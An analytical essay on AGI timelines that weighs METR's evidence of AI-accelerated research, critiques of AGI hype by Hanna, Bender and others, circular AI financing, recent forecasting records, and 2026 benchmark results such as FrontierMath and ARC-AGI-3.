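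Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on agents. A laboratory that can't pay this much will not get the same acceleration, so self-improvement may widen the gap between companies before the one between machines and people.

### A jump or a loop?

Neither study shows whether *p* is above 1. METR observed one increase in speed and, as Thorstad objects about the Turing example, a single increase doesn't show that others will follow. Suppose a research project used to take ten months, and agents now do four months' worth of it almost instantly. The other six months' worth still takes six months, so the project goes 1.67 times as fast, which is the ratio of 2 to 1.2 in METR's estimate. If agents never learn to do the rest, the acceleration ends there.

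METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. These findings are evidence against Thorstad's expectation of an early slowdown, though a bottleneck may be hard to notice until everything else has become faster. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The assumption that it compounds is the proportionality thesis again, which now has some evidence behind it but is still unproven.

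We would learn more by repeating the measurement in late 2027. If Anthropic's pace is still about twice the old rate, agents will have given research a single large boost. If the pace has doubled again, and in less time, that would be strong evidence for a loop, and the critics would need to show that the need for permission, factories or human judgement will stop it. They could look for such limits now by recording how long each new model spends waiting for chips, tests and approval. If that wait stayed at three months while everything else sped up, it would restrain a takeoff, and the critics would have a much stronger argument than a general appeal to social complexity.

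Outsiders can't yet make that record. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But readers who want to know whether the loop has begun have to rely on a few people who saw the data under conditions set by the company they were assessing.

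## Do the critiques bear on when AGI will arrive?

Readers who cannot see a laboratory's data often judge a forecast by asking why someone would make it. Critics of the AGI story have several answers, including commercial interest and ideology. Such an answer can bear on the forecast in three ways:

- It can explain why people believe the forecast, which does not show that the forecast is false.
- It can show that they would believe it whatever the evidence. Their testimony then counts for little, but independent measurements count as much as before.
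- It can show that belief brings investment and that investment brings progress. The belief then makes the forecast more likely to come true.

### Motives, testimony and measurements

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender mainly explain why people believe in AGI. They call AGI a "vague signifier" that helps executives avoid accountability while collecting billions from investors and the public. We could accept this account of why executives like the term and still not know what their engineers will have built by 2030.

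An explanation of why someone makes a claim has more force if it shows that they would make it whether or not it was true. Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, then hears an executive announce that it is coming by then. If the executive needs investors so badly that he would say this with 90% probability whether it was true or false, the reader's estimate should stay at 20%. An engineer with nothing to sell might be twice as likely to say it if it were true as if it were false. Hearing her should raise the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of 33%. A reader who had trusted the executive as much as the engineer should go back from 33% to 20% on learning of his motive. But the motive gives no reason to go below 20%, because the executive is no more likely to make the announcement if it is false.

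Surveys can have a similar problem. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's growth curves and relied on polls of experts instead. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that people who answer a questionnaire about AGI probably already take the idea seriously. In the more recent polls, only 31% of the people approached replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran.

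Uneven response rates could skew a survey considerably. Suppose 1,000 researchers receive a questionnaire, and 60% of the 300 who take AGI seriously reply, but only 20% of the other 700 do. Researchers who take AGI seriously would then supply 56% of the 320 replies, though they make up only 30% of the field.

Some measurements avoid this problem. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, in a formal language that a computer can check. Critics can still object to which problems people chose, but nobody's hopes or investments affect whether a proof is valid.

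### How belief can bring AGI closer

Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A company that expects a rival to build AGI has a strong reason to build it first, and its spending then gives the rival the same reason.

When investors expect AI companies to earn a great deal, they lend them money or buy their shares. The companies use the money to build data centres and train better models, which bring in customers and support the investors' expectations. Cloud companies once paid for most of this from their profits, but they now also borrow heavily. On 26 November 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank also said that AI investment had supported global growth.

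Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's figures. The largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. With chip makers and data-centre operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government. The cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The commitments include leases and guarantees for separate companies that own the data centres, so outsiders can't easily tell who would have to pay if something went wrong.

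Circular financing can make the loop look stronger than it is. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in a laboratory that spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in extra sales, and its share price may rise. The laboratory gets the chips and may train a better model with them, but neither company has yet sold anything to an outside customer.

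The growth estimates by Genewein and colleagues give a rough idea of how far such spending could move the date of AGI's arrival. They estimate that cheaper computing and better algorithms would together raise effective compute 4.5-fold a year even if spending stayed level. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI requires 10,000 times today's effective compute.

| Spending on hardware | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to reach AGI |
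|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 11.25-fold | 3.8 years |
| Stays level | 4.5-fold | 6.1 years |
| Halves every year | 2.25-fold | 11.4 years |

In this example, investors' belief changes the date by years, but AGI arrives in every case. The table probably understates the effect of a long slump, because laboratories with less money would run fewer experiments and so find fewer improvements to their algorithms. If no amount of computing power or improvement in methods would lead to AGI, investors' belief could not bring it about.

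### The loop in reverse

The Bank warned that the financing could come under strain if people came to expect less revenue from AI. Lenders would then ask for higher interest and share prices would fall. Companies would cancel data centres, models would improve more slowly, and investors would have a new reason for doubt. Investors saw a milder fall in November, when companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in a week, though prices partly recovered.

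Such a fall could happen without disappointment with the technology. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology fell. If the price of a task falls tenfold and customers buy only five times as many tasks, revenue halves, even though the machines are no less capable and people use them more. A crash would therefore be poor evidence that AI had reached a technical limit, although it could delay AGI.

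Sceptics can also help make their own forecasts come true. If enough investors believed that AI was a bubble, they would sell, and the laboratories would have less money for research. Progress would then slow, which would seem to confirm that the sceptics had been right about the technology.

Several things would limit the damage. Customers now pay for part of the spending, and finished data centres would remain if their owners went bankrupt, though chips go out of date much sooner than buildings. *Toward AI Realism* (2024), an essay in the Marxist journal *Spectre*, adds that military budgets would almost certainly pay for AI research even if venture capitalists stopped.

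The loop also complicates forecasting. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. One of their methods uses AI companies' revenue, which is sensible because customers rarely keep paying for something useless. But if some of the customers are start-ups spending their investors' money, the revenue partly reflects those investors' belief in AI, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

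### Rival histories of technology

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, argue that people disagree about AGI's effects mainly because they hold different views of technological history. "Transformationalists" expect AI to change society profoundly. Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, think this is inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it is likely. Weak "skeptics" also make long-run models but expect growth to level off. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can make useful forecasts that far ahead.

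For example, Kurzweil used much of the forecaster Theodore Modis's data, but he drew an exponential curve where Modis saw the middle of an S-curve, which rises quickly and then flattens. On an S-curve, the percentage growth rate is *r* × (1 − *x*/*K*), where *x* is the present level, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the rate at the start. The growth rate is still 99% of *r* at 1% of the ceiling, and 90% of *r* at 10%. Early data therefore rarely show which curve is right, and each man can choose between them based on his own view of history.

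Assuming that growth will hit a ceiling is as risky as assuming it won't. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72% of people. In the United States, adoption has passed 90%.

Fisher and Severini say that the dispute depends on three questions whose answers are "not liable to scientific proof": whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stagnate. They are right that nobody can prove an answer in advance, but people can still learn which forecasters to trust by checking their past predictions, as they do with weather forecasts.

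The question about intelligence also matters less for a forecast than for philosophy. A forecaster can predict when a machine will do an accountant's job at a certain cost without deciding whether the machine understands the accounts.

The question about innovation is the easiest to test. Fisher and Severini argue that growth stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, and leads to something like the singularity if innovations multiply faster. They cite a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years. At that rate, total research effort must grow by about 5.5% a year just to keep progress steady. If AI raised effective research effort by much more than that for a decade, and drugs, crops and chips improved no faster than before, bottlenecks would be outpacing innovations. If progress in those fields sped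 up, transformationalists would have a much stronger case. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic favours the transformationalists, but it concerns only one kind of research.

The economist Daron Acemoglu also makes a claim that could be tested. He argues that when there is no good information about which outcome is best, an AI system has to learn from what people do, and so will not do better than them. The recent results in mathematics don't refute this, because a proof is either valid or not, which gives the system a clear standard of success. Management would be a fairer test. A chain of shops could put AI in charge of some branches and experienced managers in charge of similar ones, then compare profits, staff turnover and complaints after two years. If the branches run by AI did clearly better, that would count against Acemoglu's claim.

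Fisher and Severini also ask too much of people who expect AGI soon by saying they must argue that technology will keep improving exponentially. AGI could arrive soon even if progress slows sharply. For example, if AI needs three more doublings of some ability to reach AGI, and these take one, two and four years, AGI arrives in seven years.

### How recent forecasts did

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

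| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: by the end of 2026, AI does software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% success | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | An annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026 |
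| Most forecasters: AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Most forecasters: no large effects on GDP or employment yet | None yet |

These results fit poorly with the view that commercial interest explains company leaders' forecasts. The leaders had the strongest motive to exaggerate, yet their forecasts were among the most accurate. Todd suggests that when they promised something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well. They may have had a motive to exaggerate and still known more than outsiders did. A critic can fairly discount their forecasts before seeing how earlier ones turned out, but their record is now a reason to discount them less.

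AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Even if enthusiasts were more likely to answer this survey too, its median date was not too early.

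The panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) was closer. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the chance is the same each year for 15 years, that is about 6% a year, so a solution in 2026 would come much earlier than the panel had reason to expect, though it would not contradict the forecast. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

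Part of the trouble was a mistake about percentages. A model that goes from 2% to 4% on a test seems to have barely improved, so a forecaster may expect another two points next year. But if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 64% after four more steps. Todd admits that he made this mistake and assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might not last.

"Almost everyone" is too strong, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at another survey, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%, and AI's progress in mathematics far exceeded the forecasts only in 2026. The same forecasters expected 60% on a test of simple computer use, where AI reached 72.6%. Their only big miss was on a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 points too low.

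The six forecasts in the table are also not independent tests. If AI progress speeds up generally, results in mathematics, programming and revenue will all beat expectations, so a forecaster who missed the speed-up will be wrong several times for one reason. The forecasts also cover only 18 months. They show that people who expected AI to stall in that period were wrong, but they don't show how fast it will improve in the 2030s.

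The last row is evidence against the expectation that better models would change the economy at once. AI went from struggling with FrontierMath to solving nearly all of it without any large effect on employment. Companies may need years to reorganise their work, or the remaining tasks may be harder for AI than the tests suggest. These two explanations imply quite different dates for AGI, and we can't tell from a benchmark score which is right.

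### What the tests of 2026 measured

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem in September. Epoch AI, which runs the test, then declared the tier saturated.

AI has now solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, which is a weaker achievement than solving them all in one sitting. A model with a 70% chance on each problem would score about 70% in a single run, but over four attempts it would have a 99% chance of solving any given problem at least once. Repeated attempts may be good enough for a mathematician who can check the answers, but the 70% matters more to a patient who needs the right dose the first time.

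ARC-AGI-3 instead puts a system into simple, unfamiliar games without explaining the rules or the goal, so the system has to explore, work out how the game behaves and plan. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which it carries forward only the notes it selects. With an adapted setup that also preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9%, at a lower cost. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

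The headline of *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives the harness too much credit, because this adapted setup let the model reuse its own reasoning. But the 37-point gap supports the critics' view that a claim of human-level intelligence depends on people's choices about the test. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, again only with a special setup.

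The year's ARC competition also offers a little evidence against Kasy's view that only companies can now compete to build such systems. The winning score on the older ARC-AGI-2 test, which uses visual puzzles, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Four teams passed 85% with open-source programs that run without an internet connection. However, a program that solves puzzles is far from a general model.

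Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of large language models, called GPT-6 Astra a genuine advance. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) disputes claims by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that success on ARC-AGI-3 proves AGI. He expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks and the best results where answers are easy to check. His prediction would be wrong if AI soon ran an office or a long building project as reliably as it proves theorems.

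### When do forecasters expect AGI?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's views from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercial system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It also has to cost no more than five times as much as the professional. A perfect score on a set of games or mathematics problems would not meet this definition.

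The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these figures gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The question was when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so the forecast is partly about expert opinion. The predicted date will be later than the date at which a machine could do the work if experts are slow to accept that it qualifies, and could be earlier if excitement sways them.

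The panel had already begun to raise its estimates of AI's impact by 2040, which participants rated on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Since the summer of 2025, the average rating had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Experts also expected AI to handle 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model that had nearly reached that level, at 3.1 hours.

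These dates also came before the mathematical results of September, which might be a reason to move them earlier, though cautiously. The forecasters underestimated progress on tests with clear answers, but the panel's definition covers every desk job, including those in which people disagree about what good work is. The forecasters were right about GDP and employment, which are closer to that definition.

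### Which critical claims has progress overtaken?

Near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, as Stewart reports, and customers' spending has beaten most forecasts. The common complaint that general AI models are solutions without a problem is therefore harder to believe than it was when ChatGPT was a novelty. Dhaliwal's narrower point, that companies built the models first and looked for uses afterwards, may still be right as history, but people have since found uses for them.

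Another of Hanna and Bender's claims looks weaker now. In June 2025 they wrote that chatbots were good at one thing, predicting words from other words, and complained that talk of AGI made people think such programs could do science on their own. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics from little more than a statement of the question. That description may still fit how engineers train the models, but it was a poor guide to what the models would be able to do.

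Marcus's record is similar. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make great progress in mathematics, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

Other criticisms in *The Myth of AGI* do not depend on what the models can do. Hanna and Bender mention that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, suggested AI could help to solve homelessness. A very capable machine could design cheaper housing and find the best sites for it, but it could not make the neighbours accept the buildings or settle who should pay for them. They also criticise Altman's idea of "universal basic compute", under which everyone would get a share of access to a powerful AI. Someone with a share could use the machine for a few hours a month, but would have no say in what its owner trains it to do or whether the owner changes the terms.

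Progress in AI does not settle the question of ownership, but makes it more important. A company that owns a machine for writing advertisements gives its rivals reason to worry, while one that owns a machine able to do most desk jobs also worries everyone who works at a desk. Critics who object to concentrated ownership therefore gain nothing by insisting that the machines are weak.

### A myth or a machine?

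*Toward AI Realism* makes this argument from within the left. It criticises "debunkers", who treat AI as pure hype, and compares them to 1990s journalists who thought the internet was a fad. AI realists would learn how the models work, measure their effects over months and years, and admit their mistakes.

The argument is partly economic. People may buy a consumer product because it is fashionable, but a firm that buys a factory machine wants higher profits and will drop it if profits don't rise. The essayist concludes that excitement can't keep firms using a useless production technology, and that competition will force them to adopt a useful one. This is a good reason to expect hype about useless tools to fade eventually. But the Bank of England's warning shows that expectations matter a great deal in the meantime, because companies borrow to build data centres years before they know what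 the centres will earn.

The realist's own essay, from June 2024, has a mixed record. It correctly predicted that AI would keep advancing. It also expected employment to decline in many sectors, but no large effect on the economy has appeared yet. It said that models reasoned weakly and could not reliably act for their users, and both claims are now out of date. But it presented several of these limits as true at the time of writing, so readers knew that they might change.

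Hanna and Bender do not name any result that would lead them to stop calling AGI a myth. Since they think the term has no precise meaning, they can always reply that a new achievement isn't AGI. A company can use the same vagueness to claim that its system is AGI. The panel's definition would help both sides, because a critic could say in advance which occupations AI will still fail at in 2030, and a company could say which ones AI will be able to do.

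The two camps agree about much of the politics. The Spectre essayist wants collective ownership of data and machines, arguing that the models are made from everybody's writing and work. Hanna and Bender want readers to ask which social problems the promoters of AGI are covering up. But the two camps give different advice to someone who has to act now. Suppose an employer tells a union of insurance clerks that AI will soon do half of their work. If the union treats this as a myth, it may refuse to discuss redundancies and have no agreement in place when they come. If it believes the employer and the machine then fails, it may have accepted lower pay unnecessarily. The union could instead ask for severance pay and a share of the savings, both starting only when the system handles a set proportion of real claims without a clerk's help. It could sign that agreement without deciding which critics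 are right about the machines.
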